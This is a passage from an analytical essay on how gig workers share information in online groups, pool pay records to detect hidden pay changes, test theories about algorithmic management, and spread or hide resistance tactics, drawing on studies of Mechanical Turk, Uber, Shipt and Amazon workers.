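| Large private chat | Often hundreds of people | Partial, since phone numbers or profiles may be visible | Mixed, though a member has often invited the newcomer | Members can search it |
| Public forum | Thousands of people | High on Reddit, lower on Facebook | Low for any one post, higher when several people confirm it | Anyone can search it, including employers |

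Some gig workers search for earlier posts about their problem before asking a question, so advice given to one driver can help others months later, though it may be out of date by then.

Platforms could not see into the private chats that Bonini and colleagues observed, but this privacy depended on the members. The researchers got in because members they already knew vouched for them, and then announced who they were. Someone working for a platform could get in the same way without revealing their employer.

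### A map of 10,000 online workers

In 2014, Gray and colleagues posted a task on Mechanical Turk that paid 25 cents for marking one's location on a map, which took less than a minute. Of the 4,856 people who completed it, 41.3% said they had found it through an online forum and 36.0% by searching the site. Forums brought in 55.4% of participants on days when more than 100 people took part, compared with 21.8% on quieter days. Many of the busiest periods coincided with forum posts about the task. But the task paid unusually well for the time it took, which gave people more reason to mention it, so forums may bring fewer workers to ordinary tasks.

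Friends also told each other about work directly. Fareed, who lived in Hyderabad, had a circle of about 150 Facebook friends who phoned each other when good work appeared and hung up before the call connected to avoid the charge. About a quarter of the workers surveyed had heard of Mechanical Turk from a friend. In India, where fake online jobs were common, a friend's recommendation helped people judge whether the site was genuine.

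Some workers paid for help with getting started. Joseph, a student in Kerala whose own application had failed, bought an account from an agency, but Mechanical Turk soon suspended it. He then found a man on Facebook who let him use a different account in return for 20% of his earnings. Joseph considered this man a "work friend" and could not have worked on the site or cashed its cheques without him.

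In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) mapped which workers were in touch with each other. In August and September 2015, 10,354 workers, probably nearly everyone active on the site at the time, completed a task that paid $1. Each worker chose a nickname and could exchange it with people they knew. Workers had to enter another worker's nickname to add a link to them, so a link normally meant that the two had communicated.

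Only 1,389 workers (13.4%) had any links. The 5,268 links among them gave each an average of 7.6 contacts, but the median was two and one worker had 321. A small number of well-connected workers therefore held much of the network together. Chains of contacts joined 994 of the connected workers into a single cluster, so news could in principle travel far.

In 86.2% of links, workers communicated only through forums. But many more people used forums than had links to anyone. Among workers with no links, 55.5% used a forum, or almost 5,000 people. Some of them must have had contacts but not exchanged nicknames. Many of the others probably used forums to read about work without getting to know anyone.

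Workers on forums mostly talked about tasks, while those who communicated one-to-one talked less about tasks and more about daily life. One-to-one contact was much more common outside the United States, where 76.7% of linked pairs used it. Among US pairs, 91.1% communicated through forums. About 30.2% of non-US pairs talked about daily life, compared with 12.5% of US pairs.

Requesters had rejected an average of 1.4% of connected workers' tasks, compared with 2.6% for unconnected workers. This small difference matters because many requesters only accept workers with very few rejections. Connected workers also tended to find the mapping task sooner. Their contacts' advice may have helped, but they had also been on the site longer, and successful workers may be keener to join a forum.

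### Nearby competitors and distant strangers

*Together But Alone* (Yao, Weden and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews in July 2020 with 20 US gig workers who drove passengers, delivered food or groceries, or did household jobs through apps. Sixteen of them belonged to groups on Facebook or Reddit. A grocery shopper in New York found her state's Facebook group more helpful than national ones because she recognised the supermarkets people mentioned. Members of national groups lacked this local detail, but they could describe what was happening in other cities.

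Distant strangers could also be more honest because they were not competing for the same work. Another shopper thought that people on Reddit gave franker answers than members of Facebook groups for the same app, who did not want more competition. Workers with useful local knowledge therefore had more reason than distant strangers to withhold it.

One food courier knew a restaurant that gave him one $30 order after another, each only about five minutes' drive away. He would have told a friend who asked, but he would not post it in a group. Suppose the restaurant has six such orders in an evening. He earns $180 if only he knows about it, or $90 if he splits the orders evenly with a friend. If a post attracts ten more couriers, the 12 of them earn an average of $15 each.

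Other information keeps its value when people share it. A workaround for a fault in the app works just as well after a thousand people have read about it. Requesters on Mechanical Turk often post many copies of a task, so a worker loses little by telling a friend about it until the copies run out. This may be why Fareed's friends called each other about good work while the courier kept quiet about his restaurant.

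Thirteen of the 20 people Yao and colleagues interviewed read posts but rarely wrote any, and four gave competition as their main reason for not sharing what they knew. One of them had spent several months working out how to do well on Uber and thought others should "pay for their lessons too". Some experienced workers also lost patience with beginners, whom they saw as competing for a limited number of orders.

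Nearby and distant peers can also disagree when they are not competing for orders, as P5's colleagues and the strangers on Reddit did about her tracker.

### What people post

Yao and colleagues also sorted 1,656 posts from online groups for ride-hailing drivers by the kind of support they sought or gave. Of these, 173 came from a New York Facebook group, 162 from the Reddit forum r/uberdrivers and 1,321 from eight other Facebook groups. The caption to their results gives the total as 1,321, but the percentages match only 1,656. The 329 rants, for example, are 19.9% of 1,656 but 24.9% of 1,321.

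| Kind of post | Number | Share of 1,656 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a solution to a problem | 433 | 26.1% |
| Asks about others' experiences | 349 | 21.1% |
| Describes the writer's own experience | 346 | 20.9% |
| Passes on outside information | 197 | 11.9% |
| Rant | 329 | 19.9% |
| Humour | 142 | 8.6% |
| Compassion or prayer | 61 | 3.7% |
| Commercial | 54 | 3.3% |
| Offers practical help | 7 | 0.4% |

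The first four rows add up to the 80% that Yao and colleagues report as informational. But a post could belong to more than one category, so the real share may be lower. If every post fell into at least one category, the share was between 64% and 80%. Much of this information concerned problems that no official help page covered well. In spring 2020, when the US government extended unemployment benefits to gig workers, about a fifth of the posts in the New York group were about claiming them. Drivers compared the messages they had received and asked each other what to do next.

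Only seven posts offered practical help, but Bonini and colleagues describe a good deal of it among couriers. In China and India, a courier whose electric bike ran out of power could message the group, and someone nearby would bring a spare battery. After attackers beat a courier in Naples and stole his moped, a chat group of about 200 members raised almost €2,000 for him within two hours. Ten drivers in Mexico kept a separate safety chat where they shared their live locations and reported when they started and finished work.

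Some of this difference comes from the type of group, since members of a nationwide forum live too far apart to help in person, for example by bringing someone a battery. Local hardship may also matter, because Bonini and colleagues found that mutual aid developed more easily in poorer cities. But they describe striking cases from a year of observation and did not count how often couriers asked for help and received none.

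Sympathy was scarce in the US groups, where there were more than five rants for every post expressing compassion. The count probably understates sympathy, because people usually offer it in replies to other people's posts. But the interviews also suggest there was little of it. Some workers ignored rants, and others resented them for burying questions from people who needed help. None of the 20 workers interviewed had made a friend through the groups, and all of them said they turned to family or friends when they felt low during the pandemic. One delivery worker, who asked, "Why would I be friends with other drivers?", saw everyone waiting for orders as a competitor.

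Even ordinary information could comfort workers. When the DoorDash delivery app crashed, one worker looked online and found three or four others with the same problem, which made him feel that he "wasn't the only guy". Such reassurance may be especially valuable to workers who suspect the system has singled them out.

Reading about other people's troubles can also spread mistrust. One ride-hailing driver read in the group that Uber had closed drivers' accounts over passengers' unproven complaints. This had not happened to him, but he found it "very disturbing" and began planning what he would do if it did. Reading about it helped him prepare, but it also gave him a new reason to expect unfair treatment.

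The groups reached only a minority of drivers. Uber had about 750,000 drivers in the United States in 2017. Yao and colleagues compare this with about 68,000 users of r/uberdrivers (9%) and 28,000 members of a large national Facebook group (4%). A footnote in their paper gives a much higher figure for the Reddit forum, apparently 165,000, which would be 22%. The comparisons are rough because some members no longer drive and people can read Reddit without joining.

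Chance also affected who joined. Ten of the 16 group members had come across their groups while searching for information or through a friend who did gig work, and none had found one through a platform's official channels. People who join while looking for practical information may not already have a grievance, so it is somewhat less likely that the groups consist only of people who were hostile to the platforms from the start.

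### Whether contact reduces loneliness and burnout

*Über-Alienated* finds that platform workers in Canada tend to be lonelier and feel more powerless than other workers, based on two national surveys of about 2,460 workers each. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), which covers gig work in India, recommends peer support networks to reduce the isolation workers feel when they can no longer take a complaint to a person.

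*A Mixed-Methods Study on the Causes and Alleviation Strategies*, by Liang, Cao and Yu, gives some evidence that contact between workers helps. The researchers collected data from 304 Chinese gig workers in three stages. Those who interacted more in online communities felt less lonely and powerless, which was in turn associated with less burnout (exhaustion caused by work). The qualitative part of the study led the researchers to conclude that joining WeChat groups and forming "weak ties" (casual acquaintances) can also help, so workers may benefit from a chat group without making close friends in it.

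Collecting data in stages makes it easier to tell whether chatting or lower loneliness came first, but people who are already less lonely may also be more inclined to chat. Less burnout also doesn't necessarily mean more resistance. A worker who feels supported might find the energy to challenge the platform, or might just be able to keep working for it.

The other study compares reading online communities with contributing to them. Sophie Pychlau followed 95 gig workers for ten days for her doctoral research, *Bonding Without the Break Room* (University of Oregon). She expected them to feel a stronger sense of belonging when they contributed and a weaker one when they only read. They did feel they belonged more on days when they contributed, but reading without posting also seemed to help, at least once she accounted for the difficulties workers had with relationships in their gig work.

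The study compares one day with another, so its result doesn't depend only on differences between sociable and unsociable people. A good day could still make someone more likely to post, so posting may not be the cause. Pychlau's finding about reading is less certain because it depended on a statistical adjustment. If it holds up, groups may help many more people than those who post in them, including the silent majority of Yao and colleagues' interviewees.

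Pychlau also expected loneliness to lead workers to these communities but found no evidence that it did. Many may come for information and feel less alone as a result, as the DoorDash worker did when the app crashed.

### Fear of retaliation

De Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*, write that many workers also hesitate to share their earnings, methods or complaints because they fear that competitors will use the information or the platform will retaliate. They take this from earlier research and did not measure how common the fear is. The fear is reasonable when workers use channels their employer can read. A pseudonym on a public forum offers some protection, but a complaint that gives the date, place and details of a trip may still identify its writer.

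De Jong and colleagues measured how well workers understood gig work. They showed 236 people who did paid tasks online five statements that the researchers considered myths, and 227 agreed with at least one. One statement was that any two platform workers who put in the same hours and labour on the same task receive equal pay. If workers regularly compared their earnings, fewer people should believe this. But the 227 may include people who agreed only that gig workers can make a living during hours that suit them, perhaps because it was true of their own work. The result suggests that knowledge spreads unevenly among workers, but it probably overstates how misinformed they are.

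### Whether algorithmic management makes workers less helpful

Algorithmic management gives workers more reason to ask each other for help, but it may also make them less willing to give it. Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues tested whether it reduces willingness to help in five studies with 3,153 participants in total (*Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, 2024). They attribute the reduction to workers seeing other people more as objects.

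*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) describes several studies. In the first, researchers surveyed workers in transport, distribution and logistics and found that those under algorithmic management were less inclined to help colleagues. This held after the researchers accounted for differences in the workers' jobs, employers and personal characteristics.

They then ran an experiment with a German van-rental company, which gave stronger evidence about cause. About 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans, and either an algorithm or a person, assigned at random, guided and evaluated each worker. Afterwards, the researchers asked the workers to advise others on how to write a good slogan. Workers under the algorithm gave about 20% less advice, and it was of lower quality. Their slogans were about as good as the other group's, so they had not put less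 effort into everything.

However, the experiment tested only one kind of help, advice that workers gave to strangers because the people running the task had asked for it. Workers who disliked the algorithm may have held back to give less to the company, and they might still warn a fellow driver about an unfair rule. Mistrust of management could even make people more willing to help each other against it, but the experiment did not test this.

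Another study suggests that the effect depends on what the software does. Participants read about a workplace where a manager, with or without an algorithm, either evaluated workers or planned their schedules. The algorithm reduced participants' willingness to help only when it was used for evaluation, which fits Schlund and Zitek's results. This happened even though a human manager was still involved.

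People who care strongly about the work may react differently. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 US volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that addresses food insecurity. Being evaluated by AI instead of humans reduced effort by 11–14% among volunteers with little commitment to the cause, but had no effect on strongly committed volunteers. Helping a charity is different from helping a colleague, but workers' loyalty to their group might similarly protect their willingness to help.

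Regular contact may also protect workers' willingness to help each other. In the logistics survey, algorithmic management was less strongly linked to unwillingness to help among workers who often socialised with each other. But helpful people may seek out more company, so the survey cannot show that contact made the difference. Drivers and couriers who rarely meet have fewer colleagues to ask for help, and if contact does matter, those colleagues may also be less willing to give it.

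## How groups work out what the system measures and pays

Workers usually start trying to make sense of the system together after something odd happens. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) quote a UK Uber driver on what a driver wonders when no trips arrive after two refusals: "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The driver can't tell alone, because trips also become scarce when few people need a ride.

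A driver who has waited for an offer after refusing trips can ask a group whether anyone else has seen this. Some members may reply that they also waited, while others refused several trips and got another offer at once. If most describe a wait, the group may form a theory that the app passes over drivers who refuse twice in a row. Someone tests the theory by accepting every offer for a week and reports getting more trips. The theory eventually becomes a rule of thumb, such as "never refuse two in a row", which newcomers learn without hearing the evidence.

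The test is often the weakest step. A driver who accepts every trip for a week may happen to choose a busy week. A more convincing test would have several drivers toss a coin each evening to decide whether to refuse two trips, then compare their waits. But drivers lose fares when they refuse trips, so few would do this just to settle an argument.

### Learning about a warehouse from outside it

Amazon warehouse workers share a building, unlike drivers, but they still learned about the tracking mainly from online communities, according to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025). In a two-year study, Cheon and Erickson observed three of these communities and interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 different warehouses in 12 US states. The workers rarely swapped advice in person because the pace left little time to talk and most workstations kept people apart.

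Scanners record the time between scans, and software turns the scans into an hourly rate. According to posts in the communities, new pickers, who fetch items from shelves, had to pick over 200 items an hour, and the expected rate rose to 420 in peak season. Amazon did not explain the tracking to everyone at the start. When one worker's managers told him his rate during his first week, he wondered how they knew how many packages he had handled. He preferred searching online to asking them.

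Another worker assumed that the computer tracked everything she did. When she moved from picking to delivering empty containers, she noticed that managers no longer scanned her badge. She asked her manager why and learned that managers entered this kind of work by hand. That one conversation corrected her mistake without the help of a forum.

Managers can also make it harder for workers to compare cases. When the record shows several minutes without a scan, a manager may accept the worker's explanation or issue a warning. Two workers with the same gap can therefore be treated differently, and a group might conclude that the rules allow such gaps when a manager has only chosen to excuse them.

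Cheon and Erickson recruited all their interviewees from the online communities, so they were unlikely to meet workers who learn from colleagues in the break room or never ask. Even in this sample, one worker had an arrangement with a friend at a neighbouring station. The study shows that workers in the same building can't always talk to each other, but it can't show how most Amazon staff learn about the tracking.

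### Why one worker's records are not enough

Pay is harder to work out than a scanner, because it varies from job to job even when the rules stay the same. Suppose pay per job has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $5, and the company quietly cuts the average by $1. A worker compares 50 jobs from before the cut with 50 from after it. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that luck introduces into this comparison, is

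√(5²/50 + 5²/50) = $1.00.

The error in a worker's average pay is as large as the cut, so the worker can't tell the cut from bad luck. About one worker in six would see their average pay rise despite the cut. In a group of 40, about six people would honestly report a raise, and the group might spend weeks arguing about who was right.

If the 40 workers pool their records, the standard error falls to $1.00/√40, or about $0.16. The $1 cut is more than six times that, far too large to be due to chance. One person would need records of 2,000 jobs before the cut and 2,000 after it to be this certain, and by then the company might have changed the pay again.

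This calculation treats every job as independent, but one worker's jobs tend to resemble each other. A courier may have a bad month because a busy restaurant nearby has closed, which affects many of that courier's jobs. If such shared conditions account for 5% of the variation in pay, 50 jobs from one worker give about as much information as 14 independent ones.

| Workers who pool records | Standard error if jobs are independent | Standard error if 5% of variation is shared within a worker's period |
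|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.86 |
| 10 | $0.32 | $0.59 |
| 40 | $0.16 | $0.29 |

Forty workers could still detect the cut, though less easily. Lasting differences between them, such as living in a richer area, do not distort the result because the calculation compares each worker's pay with their own earlier pay. A quiet month across the whole city is a bigger problem because it lowers everyone's pay together, so adding more workers does not reduce its effect.

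### Pooling pay records

In 2020, workers for the US grocery delivery company Shipt could check a pay change order by order because the old pay formula was public. It paid $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods, so a $50 order paid $8.75 before tips. Shipt then began to replace it with a formula it did not disclose. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, could calculate what the old formula would have paid for each new order and compare that with the actual pay. A quiet month or a run of small orders could not distort the comparison, because both figures were for the same order.

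Organisers had already begun asking workers for screenshots of their pay histories and typing the figures into a spreadsheet. Working with them, the researchers built the Shipt Calculator, which received screenshots by text message and extracted the figures automatically. Workers could text back to see their average pay, how many of their orders used the new formula and what the old one would have paid. After removing unreliable readings and workers with fewer than ten orders, Calacci and Pentland had 5,271 orders from 140 workers. The standard deviation of pay per order was $4.80 under the old formula and $5.15 under the new one, so the $5 in the example above is realistic.

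The new formula paid workers $0.57 more per order on average, yet 41% of them earned less than they would have under the old one (the paper also gives the figure as 42%). Half of those workers earned at least 10% less. The losses recurred week after week, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Two workers who reported opposite changes in pay on a forum could therefore both have been right. A group that pooled its records and looked only at the average would have concluded that pay had gone up.

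Shipt moved workers to the new formula at different times, which must have made informal comparison even harder. Some workers had orders under the new formula as early as February, while others still had orders under the old one in mid-October. Calacci and Pentland found no pattern in who switched when. They also could not explain why some workers lost out, because the only other thing they knew about the workers was their location, which did not predict the losses.

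The 140 workers came from a workforce of about 200,000. Organisers recruited them during a campaign about pay, and workers who suspected a cut had more reason to take part. The share of all Shipt workers whose pay was cut may therefore have been lower than 41%.

A screenshot can contain only what the app shows the worker. Uber drivers in the UK wanted to know how much passengers paid, which the app had stopped showing them, so Binns and colleagues used data protection law. People in the UK can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group, to do this for them. The files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers worked with the group and with drivers to choose what to measure, and 15 of the drivers discussed early charts of the data.

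Binns and colleagues mainly asked what happened after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, when it began to set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Among 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Ninety-three of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed too, so the researchers do not claim that the new pricing caused the fall. The drivers were also volunteers, who may have had more problems with Uber than most.

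### Pooling judgements and stories

Workers can also pool their opinions of employers, which takes less effort than sending in pay records. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters can reject finished work and keep it without paying. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman created Turkopticon in 2009 so workers could warn each other. Workers rate requesters on how well they communicate, how generously and promptly they pay, and how fairly they judge work. A browser add-on then shows the ratings beside each requester's tasks. The idea came from workers' answers to a survey, according to a document from the German trade union IG Metall. The founders hoped Amazon would build its own rating system, but it did not.

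Irani (2025), in *Turkopticon*, reports that 20,000 workers a month used the requester-rating site Turkopticon at its peak. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, asked 100 workers how they decided whether to work for an unfamiliar requester, and 55 named the site without prompting. They also found that when the site's servers failed, on seven occasions, workers did less for well-rated requesters who seldom posted tasks and more for well-rated requesters they probably already knew. Without the shared ratings, workers seem to have relied on their own experience.

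Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gig2Gether*, argue that general forums are too loosely organised to help workers make sense of their work. Members can get quick answers to immediate problems, but nobody tracks how complaints change over time. The researchers built a web app where workers from different platforms could record their income and expenses and share stories about problems and strategies. They recruited 16 Uber drivers, pet sitters and online freelancers. Two dropped out, one because he feared breaking Uber's rules. Over seven days, the other 14 posted 27 stories and entered 120 income records.

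The app had a page for pooled statistics, but it contained no real data during the trial. Participants could earn up to $200, so the trial shows that workers will record their income for a week when paid to. It did not test whether they would continue unpaid or whether the pooled figures would be accurate.

The page prompted participants to name theories they wanted to check. One driver said that people on Reddit were always asking whether a Tesla would bring in higher tips or hourly earnings. Another wondered whether offering passengers amenities made a difference. Stories from Tesla owners can't settle the first question, because drivers who buy one may also work longer hours or live in richer cities. The group would need records from similar drivers with ordinary cars, who have no particular reason to post about their cars.

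### How groups go wrong

Workers post most about unusual cases, which can make a group see a rule where there is none. Suppose 1,000 drivers work one evening, and 200 of them refuse two trips in a row. Refusing has no effect on waits, so one driver in ten has a long wait in both groups, which is 20 of those who refused and 80 of the others. Ten of the 20 post about it because it looks like a punishment, but only four of the 80 do, because a slow evening seems ordinary. Readers see 14 reports of long waits, ten of which followed refusals, and conclude that the app punishes refusal.

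Nobody in this example has lied or made a careless mistake. More posts of the same kind would make the group more confident without making it more accurate, because pooling reduces the effect of luck but not of selective reporting. Workers who send in a complete pay history avoid part of this problem because they report their ordinary days too, although they still choose whether to take part.

Some theories start out correct but become wrong when the company changes the system. To see how quickly knowledge of pay goes out of date, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's Uber trips and used them to predict pay in another, based on over 60 details such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on trips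 from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. A model trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023, the year Uber introduced dynamic pricing.

Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned over the years may no longer have helped them, but their results are more mixed. A score of −54 probably comes from some wildly wrong predictions, and a model trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, so some old patterns survived. Drivers could also learn new patterns, as a model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips. Forum advice is most likely to mislead drivers soon after a change, when the archive has plenty about the old system and little about the new one.

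False information can also spread because it looks like the experience of other workers. Benson and colleagues created fictional requesters on Mechanical Turk and invented ratings for them on Turkopticon, giving some 8 to 12 good ratings and others 8 to 12 bad ones. Workers completed tasks for the well-rated requesters about twice as fast as for the badly rated ones. They had been acting on the false ratings for more than two and a half days when a worker posted a list of the requesters on Reddit, pointed out how similar they were and suggested that fake accounts had written the reviews.

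Requesters, like researchers, have a reason to plant reviews. Silberman and Irani write in *Operating an employer reputation system* that one problem they faced in running the site was requesters reviewing themselves.

### How accurate shared theories are

The best evidence that pooled knowledge can be accurate also comes from Turkopticon. In another experiment by Benson and colleagues, one research assistant chose tasks from real requesters with good ratings, bad ratings or none. A second assistant did the tasks without seeing the ratings, so the ratings could not affect the assistant's effort. Well-rated requesters rejected 1.4% of the work, compared with 4.3% for unrated requesters and 7.5% for badly rated ones. The assistant earned $2.83 an hour from well-rated requesters and just under $2 from each of the other groups.

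The assistant could not have spotted this difference in earnings from the advertised prices, because well-rated and badly rated requesters both offered about 28 cents a task. Most of the difference arose because tasks from badly rated requesters took longer. The ratings were useful even though workers had a reason to keep good requesters to themselves. But a rating only has to predict how an employer will behave, which is easier than explaining how an algorithm makes decisions.

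Drivers told Binns and colleagues their theories about Uber's algorithm, which can be tested more strictly against the Uber records. Many doubted Uber's statement that it kept 25% of fares. One driver had received £32 for a trip and learned from the passenger that the fare was £64. The records show that after dynamic pricing began, Uber's share averaged 25%, as the company said, but the median was 29%. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, though a share as large as the 50% this driver found was far from typical.

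Uber's average cut was as low as 25% partly because on some trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Drivers had little reason to complain about those trips, even if they knew about them. Uber also tended to keep a larger share of higher fares, so drivers who compared only their most expensive trips would have overestimated its average cut.

Drivers also thought they were waiting longer for work, and the records support this. In most months from 2023, they spent more time waiting for an offer than carrying passengers. They blamed an influx of new drivers, which is plausible, but the records of 258 volunteers can't show how many other drivers were working.

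In the warehouse study, Cheon and Erickson conclude that workers understood the tracking well, but the researchers relied on workers' accounts and could not check them against Amazon's software. Agreement among many workers is weak evidence that an explanation is true, since they may all have read the same post.

The suspicion that Uber ignores drivers who refuse trips has been neither confirmed nor ruled out. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose hourly pay held up under dynamic pricing tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. This could mean that the system rewards drivers for accepting trips, or that drivers who got better offers had less reason to refuse them.

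## How tactics spread and how employers answer them

Once a group of workers thinks it knows how a system behaves, its members can use that understanding to earn more, avoid penalties or escape notice. They may choose among the jobs on offer, pace their work, keep their own records, contest decisions or leave. Most of these tactics eventually stop working, either because too many people adopt them or because the employer notices and changes the system.

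### One tactic from discovery to failure

*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* (2026), a study of Uber by Martin Adam and colleagues, traces this process through individual drivers. The researchers collected about 980,000 posts from UberPeople.net, a drivers' forum, and interviewed 18 drivers in the United States. They also gathered drivers' videos about app changes and 275 of Uber's release notes for the app.

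One of the drivers worked full time from 2015 to 2021. At first he did not mind that the app hid passengers' destinations, because the pay was good enough. After fares fell, he saw on a forum that other drivers were still making money. They would not explain how in public because they believed the companies had people in the forum. He joined private groups, where he learned about being in the right area when fares rose, and for a while this earned him a decent income.

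Then the tactic stopped working. By his account, everybody was using it, and Uber quickly changed the app so that drivers no longer saw the information they needed in time. He looked for another tactic, found none, began training for a different job and gave up driving.

The researchers attribute the failure to Uber's changes, but crowding could have had a similar effect, because higher fares disappear once enough drivers arrive. A driver who arrives to find the higher fare gone cannot tell whether Uber or other drivers caused it.

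The case also shows that a newcomer can struggle to learn a tactic that still works. The driver had to find a private group first, and many drivers know nobody who could invite them into one. Cameron and Rahman, in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (2022), had little success when they asked ride-hailing drivers to suggest others to interview, because most did not know any other drivers. A newcomer without contacts has only the public forum, which holds the tactics that nobody minds revealing and those that no longer work. Written advice can also go out of date quickly. Uber's 275 notes cover seven years, or about one every nine days, though many of those versions probably did not change pay or trip assignment.

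### Why workers hide some tactics and promote others

Workers who compete for the same orders have a reason not to tell each other where the good ones are. Even when workers do not compete, a tactic can lose value as it spreads, because the employer becomes more likely to notice it.

Suppose a tactic is worth $10 a week to each user until the employer stops it, and each user creates a 1% chance every week that the employer will notice. With *n* users, the weekly chance of discovery is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the tactic lasts an average of 1/(1 − 0.99ⁿ) weeks.

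| Users | Average life of the tactic | Earned by each user | Earned by all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 weeks | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 20.4 weeks | $204 | $1,020 |
| 20 | 5.5 weeks | $55 | $1,098 |
| 100 | 1.6 weeks | $16 | $1,577 |

When the number of people using the tactic rises from one to 20, the total money it brings in grows by less than 10%. Sharing the tactic mostly divides the same money among more people, so whoever discovers it does best by keeping it secret.

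A small group can still gain by trading tactics. If five workers each find one and tell the other four, each worker has five tactics that last about 20 weeks. The five are worth about $1,020 to each worker, hardly more than the $1,000 from keeping one tactic secret. But the money comes sooner and depends less on luck, which may be one reason couriers set up groups of five to ten people they trust, alongside the large chats.

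The example assumes that every user adds the same risk. If managers notice a tactic only when it changes the figures for a whole city, ten friends can share it with almost no risk, and the damage comes from the public post that recruits hundreds more.

Other tactics work better when more workers use them. Suppose a rule saves a company $5,000 a month and each complaint about it costs $20 to handle. The company would save money by dropping the rule only if it received more than 250 complaints a month, so workers who want the rule gone have a reason to tell others how to complain. Similarly, 40 workers who pool their pay records can detect a cut that one worker would miss.

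| Tactic | What happens as more workers use it |
|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Each worker gains less if others want the same jobs, but pay may rise if enough workers decline the same bad ones |
| Pacing work | Safer where the employer compares workers with each other, because the average falls too |
| Keeping one's own records | More useful, because members can compare them |
| Avoiding observation | Riskier, because managers notice a pattern |
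| Contesting decisions | More effective, because the employer has more complaints to deal with |
| Leaving | More pressure on the employer if replacements are scarce, but more competition for other jobs |

Public forums give a skewed view of resistance. Weber, Remus and Jong (2025), in *From Apathy to Algoactivism*, identified 14 kinds of resistance in more than two million texts from Reddit forums for food-delivery workers. A collection that large probably includes any tactic that workers openly recommend, but it can easily leave out one that ten friends share only in a private chat. The researchers also suggest that collective knowledge may escalate resistance or calm it. For example, a group might calm a member by explaining that a worrying message is harmless.

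### How much room a worker has during a job

Workers who act alone also have more room to resist at some points in a job than at others. Cameron and Rahman studied covert resistance, acts that a company has difficulty observing, at two platforms they call RideHail and FindWork. RideHail assigned trips to drivers, while FindWork let customers hire freelancers for projects such as software and design. One researcher drove for RideHail, and the other worked and hired people on FindWork. Together they did more than 180 interviews, and FindWork gave them the messages between freelancers and customers from 200 projects.

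Workers had the most freedom to act before a job began, when the customer could not yet rate them. Drivers phoned passengers to judge their mood and cancelled if they seemed hostile. Some drivers persuaded the passenger to cancel instead, so that the cancellation did not count against the driver. Some freelancers would not start a job until the client promised a perfect rating.

Once work had started, customers were watching, and most tactics needed their cooperation. A freelancer with a satisfied customer might suggest splitting one project into several contracts, each with its own rating. Other freelancers abandoned a project and returned the money to prevent a bad rating. One who had failed to finish a phone app refunded part of his pay, then withheld the code he had written until the customer gave him five stars.

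Workers had few options after a job ended. Drivers who expected a low rating from a passenger gave that passenger a low rating too, hoping the company would discount the complaint, but they couldn't check whether it did. Workers also disputed ratings, usually without much hope, although evidence helped. Andre, a driver in the study, used dashboard camera video to refute a passenger's refund claim, and RideHail credited him for the trip.

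Many of these tactics depend on the platform not reading workers' messages, or not acting on them, and the platform can change that at any time. FindWork later began reminding users that they were not allowed to take their conversations elsewhere, but it did not punish those who did. Cameron and Rahman suggest that platforms have to be careful about controlling workers openly because it could make them look like employers.

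Covert resistance hurts platforms, which lose their commission on abandoned projects and have to find another driver for each rejected passenger. It can also mislead the next customer, who may rely on a rating that a freelancer obtained by withholding work. Honest freelancers look worse beside inflated scores, so they have a reason to inflate their own, and a tactic that once gave workers an advantage can become necessary just to keep up.

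### Unequal means to resist

Some workers in a group may know about a tactic but be unable to use it. The Uber study describes three kinds of practice. In self-optimizing, drivers try to do better within the system, for example by accepting only some trips. In distancing, they make themselves less dependent on one company, perhaps by working for several. In confronting, they openly challenge the company through complaints, lawsuits or protest.

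Drivers need some understanding of the algorithm to exploit it, other sources of income to depend on it less, and records or allies to make the company listen. Adam says in an interview in the University of Göttingen's *New Publication on "How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management"* that workers have unequal access to these resources. He therefore warns against taking a lack of resistance as agreement with the system.

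Drivers can follow advice to decline short, poorly paid trips only if they can afford to wait. A driver with a second job can hold out for a better trip, while one with a car payment due on Friday has to take whatever comes. The advice may leave the second driver worse off, because the trips that the first declines go to drivers who cannot afford to refuse them.

Couriers also differ in how well they bear the strain. According to a summary in the appendices to *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, Weber, Remus, Geiger and Cram (2025) found that food couriers cope in several ways with the threats they see in algorithmic management. Some make sense of the system together and support each other emotionally, and some use technical skill to manipulate it. Others deny the problem and disengage, or comply more than the platform asks. Proactive coping fostered resilience and a sense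 of control, while reactive coping contributed to exhaustion and withdrawal. Exhaustion could also lead to reactive coping, since an exhausted courier has less energy to learn a new tactic or help anyone else.

This research broadens the definition of resistance to include acting in anticipation of a threat as well as reacting to one. It also shows that a researcher who counts only visible defiance will misjudge a group, because a courier who follows every instruction may be content, afraid or worn out, and the company's records look the same in each case.

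### How platforms notice a tactic

Most research on these tactics draws on workers' accounts. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, instead conducted 37 interviews with 17 managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. Twelve still worked for a platform, and five had left within the previous two years.

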